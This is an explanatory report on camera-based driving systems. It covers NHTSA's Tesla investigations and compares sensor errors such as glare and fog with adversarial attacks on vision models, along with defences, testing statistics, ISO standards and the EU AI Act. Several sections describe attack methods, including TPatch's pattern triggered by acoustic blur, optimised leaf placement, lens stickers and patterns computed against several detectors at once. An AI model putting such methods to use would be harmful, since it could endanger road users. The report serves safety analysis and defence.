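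On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage. The number of cars covered rose from about 2.4 million to 3,203,754, partly because the new stage includes models up to 2026. By then NHTSA had listed nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it had reviewed, glare or matter in the air had impaired the cameras, and the system either gave no alert or gave one only immediately before the crash. The agency found more crashes in Tesla's answers, and in each of these the car had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

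By Tesla's own analysis, the updated detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. NHTSA is now concerned about the updated system as well as the original, and is examining six more recent incidents that may be related. The agency did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had received it.

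NHTSA believes nine crashes could also be an undercount, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently. The count doesn't measure how often the system fails, because there is no comparable count of the times it noticed glare or fog and warned the driver in time.

The conditions in the investigation differ in where the camera loses information and in which defence is most likely to help.

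| Condition | Category | Where the information is lost | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun glare | Sensor error | In the lens (flare) and at the pixels (saturation) | HDR capture, lens hoods and coatings |
| Dirt or water on the lens | Sensor error | At the lens | Cleaning; software that spots marks which do not move |
| Fog, smoke or dust in the air | Visibility degradation | Between the object and the camera | Radar, lower speed |
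| Darkness | Visibility degradation, often followed by noise or blur in the camera | In the scene, where there is too little light | Headlights, longer exposure, sensors with their own illumination |

NHTSA does not say how many of the nine crashes involved glare and how many involved airborne matter. The photon-counting capability might prevent similar crashes if most of them involved glare, but it would help much less if most involved dust or fog, because the light from the object never reached the camera.

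On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a long request for information, with answers due by 12 August. The agency wants to know how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and the system switching itself off. It also asks for the system's counts of correct and false alarms, and for details of the data Tesla used to train and test it.

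In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks what led to the change and whether Tesla tested its effect on drivers. A quieter alert may annoy drivers less if many alerts are false, but they may also take longer to notice it, and at 70 miles per hour a car travels 31 metres every second.

NHTSA also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but it isn't enough to show what the company concluded.

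NHTSA also asks whether Tesla's statements to customers match what Full Self-Driving can do. Musk has written that it "can operate in all conditions", and the company has said that the system can drive in whiteouts. NHTSA notes in its letter that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system had reached its limits or that they had to intervene.

Tesla defends the system's safety mainly with figures for its whole fleet. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with Full Self-Driving engaged, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Drivers may use the system more on easier roads, which would make it look safer than it is. The figures are also a poor measure of safety in low visibility. If 1% of the miles were in glare or dust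 and the collision rate there were ten times as high, the overall rate would rise by only 9%.

In October 2026, Digital Trends still described the engineering analysis as examining whether the system recognises reduced visibility and warns drivers properly. An investigation at this stage may or may not lead to a recall. NHTSA uses the term "alleged defect", and the nine crashes do not establish that the system is defective.

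### Braking for nothing

Another Tesla investigation dealt with the opposite error, in which cars slowed down when nothing was in the way. NHTSA opened this preliminary evaluation, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), on 16 February 2022. It covered an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars. The agency had received 354 complaints but no reports of crashes.

Drivers described sudden losses of 10 to 20 miles per hour at motorway speeds, according to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026). The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely. The slowdowns happened while drivers were using cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, and automatic emergency braking did not cause them.

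The closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), is dated 29 June 2026, and news outlets reported the decision in early July. By then the evaluation covered 695,000 cars. The agency had counted about 25,900 incidents, the great majority from Tesla's own records, and still no crashes. Tesla had released software updates in early 2022 to reduce the unexpected braking. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) lists 45 reported incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the closure. The regulator closed the case because of this decline and the low risk to people in the cars.

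The complaints increased when Tesla switched from radar and cameras to cameras alone in 2021, the opposite of what one would expect if radar had been the main source of false alarms. But they also increased after Tesla announced a recall over phantom braking that year, and the publicity may have prompted more owners to complain. It is therefore unclear from the figures whether removing the radar made unexpected braking more or less common.

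A manufacturer may hesitate to make its software more cautious. Lowering the threshold for braking or alerts catches more real hazards, but it also causes more of the slowdowns that thousands of owners noticed. Raising it makes the car more pleasant to drive, but also more likely to continue into glare or dust without a warning. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to list every update since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and to say whether each one caused the system to miss more real hazards.

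## Whether one defence can serve for both, and cases that are both at once

A carmaker would save money and computing time if one defence worked against both patches and sensor error. A few defences do, but most depend on a feature of only one problem, such as noise that changes from image to image or a patch that stays within a small area.

### Averaging, masking and extra sensors

Averaging over images works well against noise and badly against a patch. Let *m* be the margin by which "stop sign" leads its closest rival in a clean image, σ the standard deviation of the noise in that margin, and *b* the amount by which a patch lowers it. If the car averages the margins from *n* images with independent noise, then

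$$P(\text{wrong label}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{(m-b)\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}\right)$$

Averaging 25 images reduces the noise to a fifth. If the margin *m* equals the noise's standard deviation σ and there is no patch, the error probability falls from 16% to about one in 3.5 million. But if a patch lowers the margin by 1.2σ in every image, averaging raises the error probability from 58% to 84%, because it reduces the noise that sometimes corrected the label to "stop sign" by chance in single images.

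A patch that works only from some angles is easier to defend against. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour and taking 30 images a second moves about 9 metres over 25 images, so its view of the sign changes. If the patch has its full effect in half the images and none in the rest, it lowers the average margin by only 0.6σ, and the error probability is about 2%.

*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reports a road test in which printed stop signs, some with computed changes, were attached to a real stop sign and a car drove towards it several times. The detector rarely misread the altered signs, because the distance and angle kept changing. It also had to be closer to recognise the unaltered prints than to recognise a real sign, so printing alone affected detection. The test is good evidence that patterns that depend on one view rarely work from a moving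 car, but attackers who use expectation over transformation select patterns that work across many views.

Masking, as in PatchCleanser, relies on the error being in one place. A mask 64 pixels wide covers about 8% of a picture 224 pixels wide, so noise or motion blur remains in the other 92%. PatchCleanser's proof of robustness also applies to small accidental obstructions, because it doesn't depend on what is under the mask or how it got there. A raindrop that fits within the assumed patch size is in effect a weak patch, as long as the rest of the picture is unchanged. Several drops would need several masks, and an out-of-focus speck has soft edges that may extend beyond the mask.

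Noise also makes pictures harder to certify, because PatchCleanser certifies a picture only if all 666 masked copies get the correct label. If noise gave each copy an independent 0.1% chance of a wrong label, only about half of the pictures would pass. The copies share the same noise, so fewer would actually fail.

Better image capture might help an attacker. Hingun and colleagues found that patches worked less well in realistic lighting, partly because shade lowers their contrast. A camera that recovers detail in a shaded sign may also recover it in the patch. This is an inference from their lighting results, since they did not compare cameras.

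Extra sensors help against both failures. Radar is unaffected by glare or by a flat sticker that hides a car or a pedestrian from the camera. This protection fails when a single cause disables both sensors at once. An engineer can estimate how often that happens by accident (0.1% in the earlier example). But an attacker can cause it deliberately by shaping one object to mislead both the camera and the lidar, so the accident rate can't be used to estimate the risk of an attack.

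Radar and lidar can't read a stop sign, but a map that records the sign works the same way whether a sticker or a low sun has hidden the sign. The map can't show whether an LED sign is lit.

### Training against attacks and training on noise

Training seems the most likely place to find a common defence, since a model that withstands the most harmful small changes should also withstand random ones of the same size. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) found, however, that the benefit depends on the kind of damage to the image.

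They explain this with frequencies. A picture is a sum of wave patterns of light and dark. The low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and carry broad shading, while the high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Fog and reduced contrast mostly change the low frequencies. Random noise changes all frequencies equally, which makes it a high-frequency error by comparison with ordinary photographs, where most of the energy is in the low frequencies. The researchers measured this for each kind of damage as

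$$\text{high-frequency share} = \frac{\lVert H(C(X) - X) \rVert^2}{\lVert C(X) - X \rVert^2}$$

*X* is the original picture, *C*(*X*) the damaged one, and *H* a filter that keeps only the high frequencies.

The researchers then compared four networks with the same design but different training. The first had ordinary training, the second trained on pictures with Gaussian noise, and the third had adversarial training, here against small computed changes to the whole image. The fourth used AutoAugment, a learned mixture of picture transformations. The researchers removed its brightness and contrast changes because the test included them. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a collection of labelled photographs of only 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five strengths of each kind of damage.

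| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Photon ("shot") noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 90.8 | 85.4 | 81.4 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Average over all kinds of damage | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

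Training on Gaussian noise and adversarial training both improved accuracy on images with noise, the blur tested, or compression, and both reduced it in fog and low contrast. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on undamaged pictures by 9 points, so some of its harm was general. That general loss could account for the 5-point drop in low contrast, but not for all of the 17-point drop in fog. The evidence of harm specific to fog and low contrast is clearer for training on Gaussian noise, which lowered accuracy by under 3 points on undamaged pictures but by 18 in fog and 25 in low contrast.

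Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on the measure. It raised average accuracy from 77.3% to 81.0%. But its corruption error, measured here relative to the ordinary network instead of AlexNet, was 108, where 100 means no change and higher is worse. This measure gives more weight to corruptions the ordinary network had handled well. In fog, for example, adversarial training raised the error rate from 10% to 27%, which is 2.7 times as high.

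Yin and colleagues tested the explanation directly by adding noise confined to particular frequencies. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two when the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, but the other two did much better against high-frequency noise. This suggests that both kinds of training had made the network rely less on fine detail and more on broad shading, which fog changes.

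Frequency alone does not determine whether training on noise will help in fog. The researchers trained a network on random noise with the same mixture of frequencies as fog, and its accuracy in the strongest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because ordinary pictures contain much of their information in the low ones.

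A noise filter is a poor defence against attacks because an attacker can search for changes in the frequencies it leaves. Several teams had proposed JPEG compression as a defence because it removes fine detail. But in these results, the computed changes that fooled the ordinary network were spread over all frequencies, and those that fooled the adversarially trained network were mostly in the low ones. AutoAugment, the best of the four methods on damaged pictures, does not prepare a network for such attacks either.

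### A smaller attack in training

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, argue that earlier tests used the wrong settings. In adversarial training, the engineer chooses ε, the largest change the simulated attacker may make to each pixel value. Most researchers had tested networks trained with ε = 8/255, which is eight brightness levels. Kireev and colleagues tried a range of values on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on damaged pictures was 74.6% with ordinary training and 73.8% with ε = 8/255. With ε = 1/255, a single brightness level, it rose to 82.7%, while accuracy on undamaged pictures fell by less than 2 points.

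The networks' confidence also became more reliable. The average gap between confidence and accuracy on damaged pictures fell from 16.6% to 10.8%. This is useful for a car that compares confidence with a threshold to decide whether to brake or warn the driver.

The gain almost disappeared on larger photographs. On damaged 224-by-224-pixel images from 100 ImageNet categories, accuracy rose only from 47.5% to 47.7%, or to 48.4% when the limit applied to the total size of the change. On CIFAR-10, accuracy in fog and low contrast still fell, as it had for Yin and colleagues.

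Kireev and colleagues also found that the usual way of training on noise, which adds noise of one strength to every picture, makes a network adapt to that strength and do worse with less noise as well as with more. When they added noise to only half of the pictures, accuracy on damaged CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 80.5% to 85.0%. Their best adversarial training reached 83.4%, so most of the benefit may not require a simulated attacker. However, the test includes noise, which favours training on noise.

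Their account helps explain why studies disagree about whether adversarial training improves accuracy on damaged pictures. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ordinary adversarial training can strongly reduce this accuracy, especially in fog and low contrast, but notes that two earlier studies found improvements. Kireev and colleagues point out that such comparisons used published networks, whose makers had chosen ε for resistance to attack. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports a new form of adversarial training that scored 0.57 points above the next-best method, standard adversarial training, on damaged CIFAR-10 pictures. The paper compares adversarially trained networks with one another, so it doesn't show that they beat a network trained only for camera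 errors.

An engineer can therefore use the same training procedure for both problems, but probably not the same trained network. The best setting for damaged pictures assumes an attacker who can change each pixel value by one level, while a sticker can change it by more than a hundred levels. These experiments also used changes spread over the whole picture, so they are only indirect evidence about patches.

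### Patches in noisy pictures

A sticker on a sign can also appear in an image that is already noisy. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested ten networks on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with patches computed by Pintor and colleagues, then added moderate noise. The table gives the results for three networks. "Attack success" appears to mean the share of pictures that received the attacker's chosen label, because it is much smaller than the share of mislabelled pictures.

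| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, patch | Accuracy, patch and noise | Attack success, patch | Attack success, patch and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 29.8% | 3.4% | 46.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7% | 60.9% | 19.7% | 7.0% | 27.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 82.7% | 68.2% | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Kumar and Agarwal give no accuracy for noise without a patch, so noise alone may have caused much of the fall in accuracy. Attack success is better evidence that noise makes a patch stronger, because random noise would not be expected to favour the attacker's label. Noise probably reduces the correct label's lead, so that a patch that was slightly too weak becomes strong enough.

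Object detectors also did worse with a patch and noise together than with a patch alone. On a standard set of street and household photographs, the average precision of YOLOv8 fell from 36.7 to 33.4 with a patch and to 15.9 with a patch and noise. These patches were not designed for detectors, and the effect of noise alone is again unknown.

Kumar and Agarwal also trained simple classifiers to tell patched pictures from clean ones. When the patch had been in the training set, one classifier was right about 98% of the time, and noise lowered this by only 2 or 3 points. With unfamiliar patches, the best combination was right 77% to 80% of the time, and noise lowered this by 5 or 6 points. Adding random noise to the training pictures did not help with unfamiliar patches in unfamiliar noise. New patches were therefore a bigger problem for these classifiers than camera noise.

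Zheng and colleagues found that how well a defence finds a patch is a worse guide to its effectiveness than how precisely the detector then finds the attacked object.

### Altered signs and bad weather in one test

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the most direct comparison of altered signs and bad weather. It reports about 2,000 simulated approaches to a stop sign in CARLA at 30 miles per hour, as well as runs with a real car and a sign partly blocked by a person.

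The researchers ran five detectors (YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR) on every image, set any confidence score below 0.2 to zero, and averaged the five scores. They also calculated the standard deviation, because an average of 0.4 could mean that all five detectors gave scores near 0.4, or that two gave scores near 1 and three missed the sign.

An approach was safe if the average confidence reached 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, and then stayed there. They calculated that distance in metres as

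$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250 f}$$

where *s* is the speed in kilometres per hour, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction between tyres and road. With a reaction time of one second, a car at 30 miles per hour needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt (*f* = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (*f* = 0.25). The researchers used the dry distance for every simulated approach, including those in heavy rain. This was lenient, because a car on a wet road would have to recognise the sign from twice as far away.

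The first 972 approaches combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. Fog and a low sun were the weather conditions with the greatest effect. Another 1,056 approaches used more extreme weather and additional obstacles, including altered signs. The table gives some of the individual cases the researchers describe. The last column gives the distance from the sign at which the average confidence finally passed 0.75.

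| Sign | Conditions | Confidence at 25.55 m | Finally passed 0.75 at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden by an ambulance | Clear day | about 0 | 13.6 m |
| Partly hidden by an ambulance | Heavy rain by day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Partly hidden by a tree | Very heavy rain, fog, low sun | 0.70 | 8 m |
| Altered | Clear day, high sun | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered | Sun ahead, described as glare | 0.40 | 8 m |
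| Altered | Dense fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

All six approaches failed the test. Adding fog and a low sun to the altered sign reduced the confidence at the stopping distance from 0.40 to 0.02, which supports the researchers' view that combinations are worse. But the detectors became reliably confident from slightly farther away in these conditions than they did with the altered sign on a clear day. An ambulance in clear weather also reduced confidence at the stopping distance more than a tree in rain and fog did. How much of the sign is visible, and from where, may therefore matter more than the number of problems.

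The published cases don't include an unaltered sign in the same dense fog and low sun, so they can't show how much the alteration contributed in the last row. The case described as glare is also doubtful, because it places the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, which the researchers elsewhere call night. The unchanged confidence of 0.40 is therefore weak evidence that glare adds nothing. As the researchers acknowledge, CARLA's simplified weather and lack of motion blur are further reasons for caution.

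The study uses the word "adversarial" for parked ambulances, trees and pedestrians as well as for graffiti and patches. In this report, a sign behind a parked ambulance is an unaltered scene. To alter the sign, the researchers changed its contrast, texture and colour, and took graffiti and patch designs from earlier research. They don't describe computing a pattern to fool these five detectors. The results are therefore evidence about signs that look wrong, such as vandalised ones, and probably understate what a patch computed for the same detectors could do.

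Comparing several detectors is a defence that doesn't depend on the cause of the error. The five detectors disagreed strongly for much of the approach to the altered sign, and also in fog and rain. A car could slow down when its detectors disagree strongly. This fails when all the detectors miss the sign together, as they did with the real car at 25 miles per hour, because there is then no disagreement to detect. An attacker could try to cause this by computing one pattern against all five.

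### Camera errors that someone causes

An attacker can leave the sign alone and disturb the camera instead. The 2023 survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* describes one such attack, Poltergeist, which disturbs the camera with sound chosen for its effect on the model. The resulting blur may look like ordinary camera shake, but because the attacker has chosen it, average accuracy under blur is not the right measure of the risk.

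Defences against sensor error still apply, because the camera has recorded a bad image. Degradation detection can flag the blur, a second sensor that works differently can keep tracking the vehicle ahead, and the manufacturer can shield the camera. But the manufacturer has to test for the most harmful blur an attacker could produce, rather than average over the blur that normal driving causes. That search may be manageable, because physical limits on the disturbance restrict which images it can produce.

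An attacker can also target the camera by putting a sticker on its lens. Kumar and Agarwal mention a translucent patch of this kind that Zolfi and colleagues introduced in 2021. The attacker needs access to the car, but the sticker then stays in view at every junction, whereas a sticker on a sign affects only the cars that pass it.

The best defence against a sticker on the lens is the one used against dirt, in which software compares successive images to find marks that don't move. The sticker stays in the same place in every image, although a faint mark is harder to find than a dark one. Masking is less suitable because a translucent sticker may affect a large part of the picture without completely hiding any of it. Cleaning the lens solves the problem even if nobody knows whether it was an attack.

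### A patch that needs a disturbed camera

*TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) combines a patch with a disturbance to the camera. The printed pattern is designed to mislead the model only when the attacker also uses sound to blur the image in a particular way. An ordinary patch can fool every passing car, so someone is more likely to notice it. With TPatch, the attacker can target a single car.

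The researchers computed the pattern to mislead the model under the chosen blur and to stay harmless under other disturbances, such as the vibration of normal driving. They tested it on three detectors and eight classifiers, and outdoors with a real vehicle. In the best outdoor results, over 150 successive images, the pattern hid an object in 100% of the images and made a false object appear in 86.4%. The researchers assumed that the attacker can obtain a camera of the same type and knows a model similar to the car's.

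Because the attack needs both the pattern and the blur, removing either one stops it. A road worker can take down the pattern, and a camera that resists the disturbance does not produce the blur. If inspection removes 50% of such patterns in time, the car detects the blur and responds safely in 80% of attacks, and the two defences are independent, then 10% of attacks get past both. This figure is optimistic because an attacker who knows the defences would try to avoid both.

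Certified masking can hide TPatch's pattern, but the usual certificate holds only if everything outside the patch is unchanged, and the blur affects the whole picture. The manufacturer would have to repeat the check on blurred pictures. Ordinary testing would also miss TPatch if engineers tested suspicious patterns only with a working camera and blur only on clean signs.

### Leaves and graffiti

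A leaf that falls on a road sign can make a model misread it, but a person can also put one there deliberately. In *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim and Szefer (2024) pasted pictures of maple, oak and poplar leaves onto photographs of five American road signs. For each sign and leaf, a program tried many positions, several sizes and eight angles, and kept the placement that made the model most confident in a wrong label.

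The program found a wrong label for 10 of the 15 combinations of sign and leaf. The classifier labelled a merge sign with any of the leaves "pedestrian crossing", with a confidence of about 97%. Only the maple leaf changed the label of the stop sign, also to "pedestrian crossing" but with a confidence of 59%, and no leaf changed the label of the yield sign.

These results don't show how often a leaf that falls by chance would mislead a car. If one placement in 1,000 causes an error, a search through 1,000 independent placements would find at least one such placement about 63% of the time, but a single random leaf would cause the error only 0.1% of the time. The leaves were also large, covering roughly 10% to 50% of the sign. On a 30-inch stop sign, 10% is the area of a square about 22 centimetres wide. The test used a small classifier and single digital pictures, so a leaf might do less harm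 to a detector that sees the sign from many distances.

Graffiti can fall under either problem. Ordinary graffiti leaves a scene unaltered in the sense used here, but the graffiti-like stickers of Eykholt and colleagues were attacks. Masking the markings, checking a map or cleaning the sign would help with either kind.

### Cause or effect

Whether a person or the wind put a leaf on a stop sign can't be determined from one image, because the two images can be identical. The car's immediate response should therefore depend on how the image is affected rather than on the cause. If something covers the sign, the car can use its map and slow down. If the whole image is blurred, it can rely more on its other sensors.

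*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) supports this approach, noting that no stop sign detector is always right, so designers already have to build control systems that cope safely when the detector misses a sign or the sign is gone altogether. The paper also questions whether a classifier is an improvement if it withstands tiny computed changes but misreads ordinary signs more often.

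The cause still matters when an engineer estimates the risk, because it should determine whether they measure frequencies or search for the worst case. If 1% of signs have a leaf on them and one leaf in 1,000 causes an error, a car will misread about one sign in 100,000 because of leaves. Someone who can search for the right place to put a leaf may cause an error almost every time at a junction of their choice, and would probably choose a busy one. A control system that copes with rare, scattered errors may not cope with repeated errors at one busy junction.

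| Case | Cause | Defence to try first | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera disturbed on purpose | Attack | Shielding, degradation detection, another type of sensor | Worst disturbance an attacker can produce |
| Sticker on the lens | Attack | Comparing successive images, cleaning | Worst pattern, including faint ones |
| TPatch | Attack | Removing the pattern or preventing the blur | Patterns and disturbances together |
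| Fallen leaf or ordinary graffiti | Accident, or no intent to fool a machine | Map, masking if it is small, cleaning the sign | How often it happens and how often it misleads |
| Leaf placed to mislead | Attack | The same as for a fallen leaf | Worst placement |

Records from many cars can reveal the cause of an error when a single image can't. A patch on a sign should affect many cars at one place, a sticker on a lens should affect one car at many places, and a low sun should affect many cars at the same time of day. TPatch would be hard to find this way because only the car the attacker chooses misreads the sign, and the record looks like a brief camera fault.

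## How tests, standards and law separate accident from attack

Suppose a manufacturer drives a car past 3,000 stop signs and the car misses none of them. If its true miss rate is *p* and the signs are independent of each other, the probability of a clean result over *n* signs is

$$P(\text{no misses}) = (1-p)^n$$

A car that misses 0.1% of signs has about a 5% chance of missing none in a test of 3,000. A car with a higher miss rate would miss at least one in more than 95% of such tests, so if a car misses none, its manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. For a test of *n* signs without a miss, the limit is roughly 3/*n*. Showing that a car misses fewer than one sign in a million therefore takes about three million signs without a miss.

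The calculation depends on how the manufacturer chose the signs. Thirty pictures each of 100 signs may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, which would put the limit on the miss rate near 3%. The conditions also have to occur as often in the test as in use. If 1% of real approaches are into a low sun, a fair sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them, and no misses in 30 shows only that the miss rate in a low sun is below about 10%. If the manufacturer tested only on clear days, the result doesn't apply to a low sun.

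The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses similar reasoning in ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), its standard for driving functions that can be dangerous even when nothing has malfunctioned. Engineers first set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre, and then a validation target, such as a test run of a given length without hazardous behaviour. If the criterion were one hazardous error per million kilometres, the system would have to drive about three million kilometres without one to show with 95% confidence that it meets the criterion. The target depends on the market and the driving scenarios.

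### When someone chooses the conditions

A random test of 3,000 signs would have only about a 0.3% chance of including a weakness as rare as the earlier one-in-a-million dirt pattern, but an attacker who finds a pattern that works can put it on any sign. A larger random test would not solve this, because the calculation depends on how often the pattern appears, and the attacker changes that.

One replacement is attack testing, in which specialists try to make the system fail. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks don't put an upper limit such as 3/*n* on the system's failure rate, because they are not a random sample of all possible attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe one team that got past 13 published defences by designing an attack for each, and another that bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. A useful test report therefore states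 what the testers knew, what they could change and how long they searched.

Certificates are stronger within their limits. PatchCleanser's covers every patch up to a certain size. Another method, randomised smoothing, gets a guarantee against small computed changes from random noise. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least *p* (above one half) under noise of standard deviation σ, no change to the image shorter than

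$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Random sampling works here because the defence adds the noise itself, after the attacker has chosen the image. With σ = 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and *p* = 99%, the guaranteed distance is 0.58. The small patch in the earlier example, which shifted 768 colour values by 100 levels each, has a length of about 10.9, so this guarantee is no help against it.

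Estimating how much effort an attack takes and why someone would attempt it can help a manufacturer decide which attacks to prepare for. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages the detector was uncertain about. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring instead of computed patterns. Someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction can also use a simple method, such as removing the stop sign or putting a bag over it. A computed patch makes more sense for an attacker who wants to affect automated cars while people still read the sign correctly.

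Attempts can increase quickly when an attack makes money. The identity-verification company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, many of them aimed at unemployment benefits. A patched stop sign offers no comparable payout, which is a reason to expect fewer attempts. But that could change quickly if someone published a pattern that anybody could print and that worked on a popular car.

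### Four standards and a UN regulation

The main vehicle standards divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, including random hardware failures and systematic mistakes in design or software. It does not cover the nominal performance of these systems, so a camera that works as specified but is not good enough falls outside its scope (ISO, 2018).

ISO 21448 covers "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or limits on what the system can do. An insufficiency becomes dangerous when a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever features of the sign and the view led to the mistake. The standard also covers a system that cannot handle an uncommon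 sign because nobody included the sign in the specification.

ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities. SAE International's *ISO/SAE21434 Road Vehicles* (2021) sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electronics, components and interfaces, from concept to decommissioning, but does not prescribe specific technology. UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity part of type approval, which a vehicle model needs before sale in the European Union and many other markets. The regulation requires the manufacturer to have a cybersecurity management system. *ISO 21434*, a page on the personal reference site ae-wiki, describes ISO/SAE 21434 as the engineering standard for putting one into practice.

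The newest document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions in AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to cover their insufficient performance. ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements for a technology that changes quickly and has so many uses, so each project must build its own argument that its AI is safe. The older standards still cover the analysis of hazards to the whole vehicle.

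The table applies these documents to three ways of misreading a stop sign.

| | Camera saturated by a low sun | Dead pixel | Patch on the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (faults) | Does not apply if the camera works as specified | Main standard | Does not apply, since nothing in the car is broken |
| ISO 21448 (performance limits) | Main standard | Relevant if the model is too sensitive to a tiny error | Excludes cybersecurity threats, though the model's weakness resembles a performance limit |
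| ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 (cybersecurity) | Relevant only if somebody aims a light at the camera | Relevant only if somebody damages the sensor | Closest fit, though the attacker never touches the car |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI) | How the model handles the washed-out image | How the model handles the missing value | The model's wrong answer, whatever its cause |

A camera saturated by sunlight fits this category best, because the sensor has a limited range, the sun is the triggering condition, and engineers can measure how often sunlight exceeds that range. The kind of glare in NHTSA's Tesla investigation also belongs here, unless a broken component made its effect worse.

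A dead pixel is a hardware fault, but a good model should tolerate one. If a single black point makes a model misread a stop sign, replacing the sensor removes the fault but does not make the model more robust. ISO lists poor robustness to variations in sensor input among the causes of hazards under ISO 21448, and acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults. The boundary between ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, which covers faults, is therefore partly a convention about which engineering measures to use.

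Adversarial patches fit the division between safety and security standards worst, because cybersecurity engineering traditionally protects computers and networks from intruders, whereas a sticker reaches the model through a camera that works normally. ISO 21448 covers effects from a vehicle's surroundings, including passive infrastructure such as road signs. Ordinary graffiti on a stop sign therefore falls under ISO 21448, but a patch designed to look like graffiti is an attack and falls under ISO/SAE 21434, even if both trigger the same weakness in the same model. The standard that applies to electromagnetic interference likewise depends on whether it comes from a nearby machine or an attacker.

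ISO/PAS 8800 could treat accident and attack together, since a wrong label is an error of the AI system whatever caused it. But its table of related publications lists ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and leaves out ISO/SAE 21434. ISO lists the document as due for revision, and the revision could add the connection to that standard.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European law makes a similar division within a single article. The European Commission's *Article 15* sets the AI Act's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. A provider may achieve this with redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan. A saturated camera or a dead pixel would come under this paragraph.

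Paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It names adversarial examples and attacks on training data and pre-trained components. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks, and the measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. A patch on a stop sign comes under this paragraph if the model's sensitivity to the pattern counts as a vulnerability, which is the natural reading.

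Neither paragraph sets a maximum error rate. Providers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article doesn't expressly require a separate figure for accuracy under attack, so a high declared accuracy may come from a test without patches. The Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could fill this gap. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in these provisions and conclude that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance. On that view, the paragraphs differ mainly in what causes the disruption.

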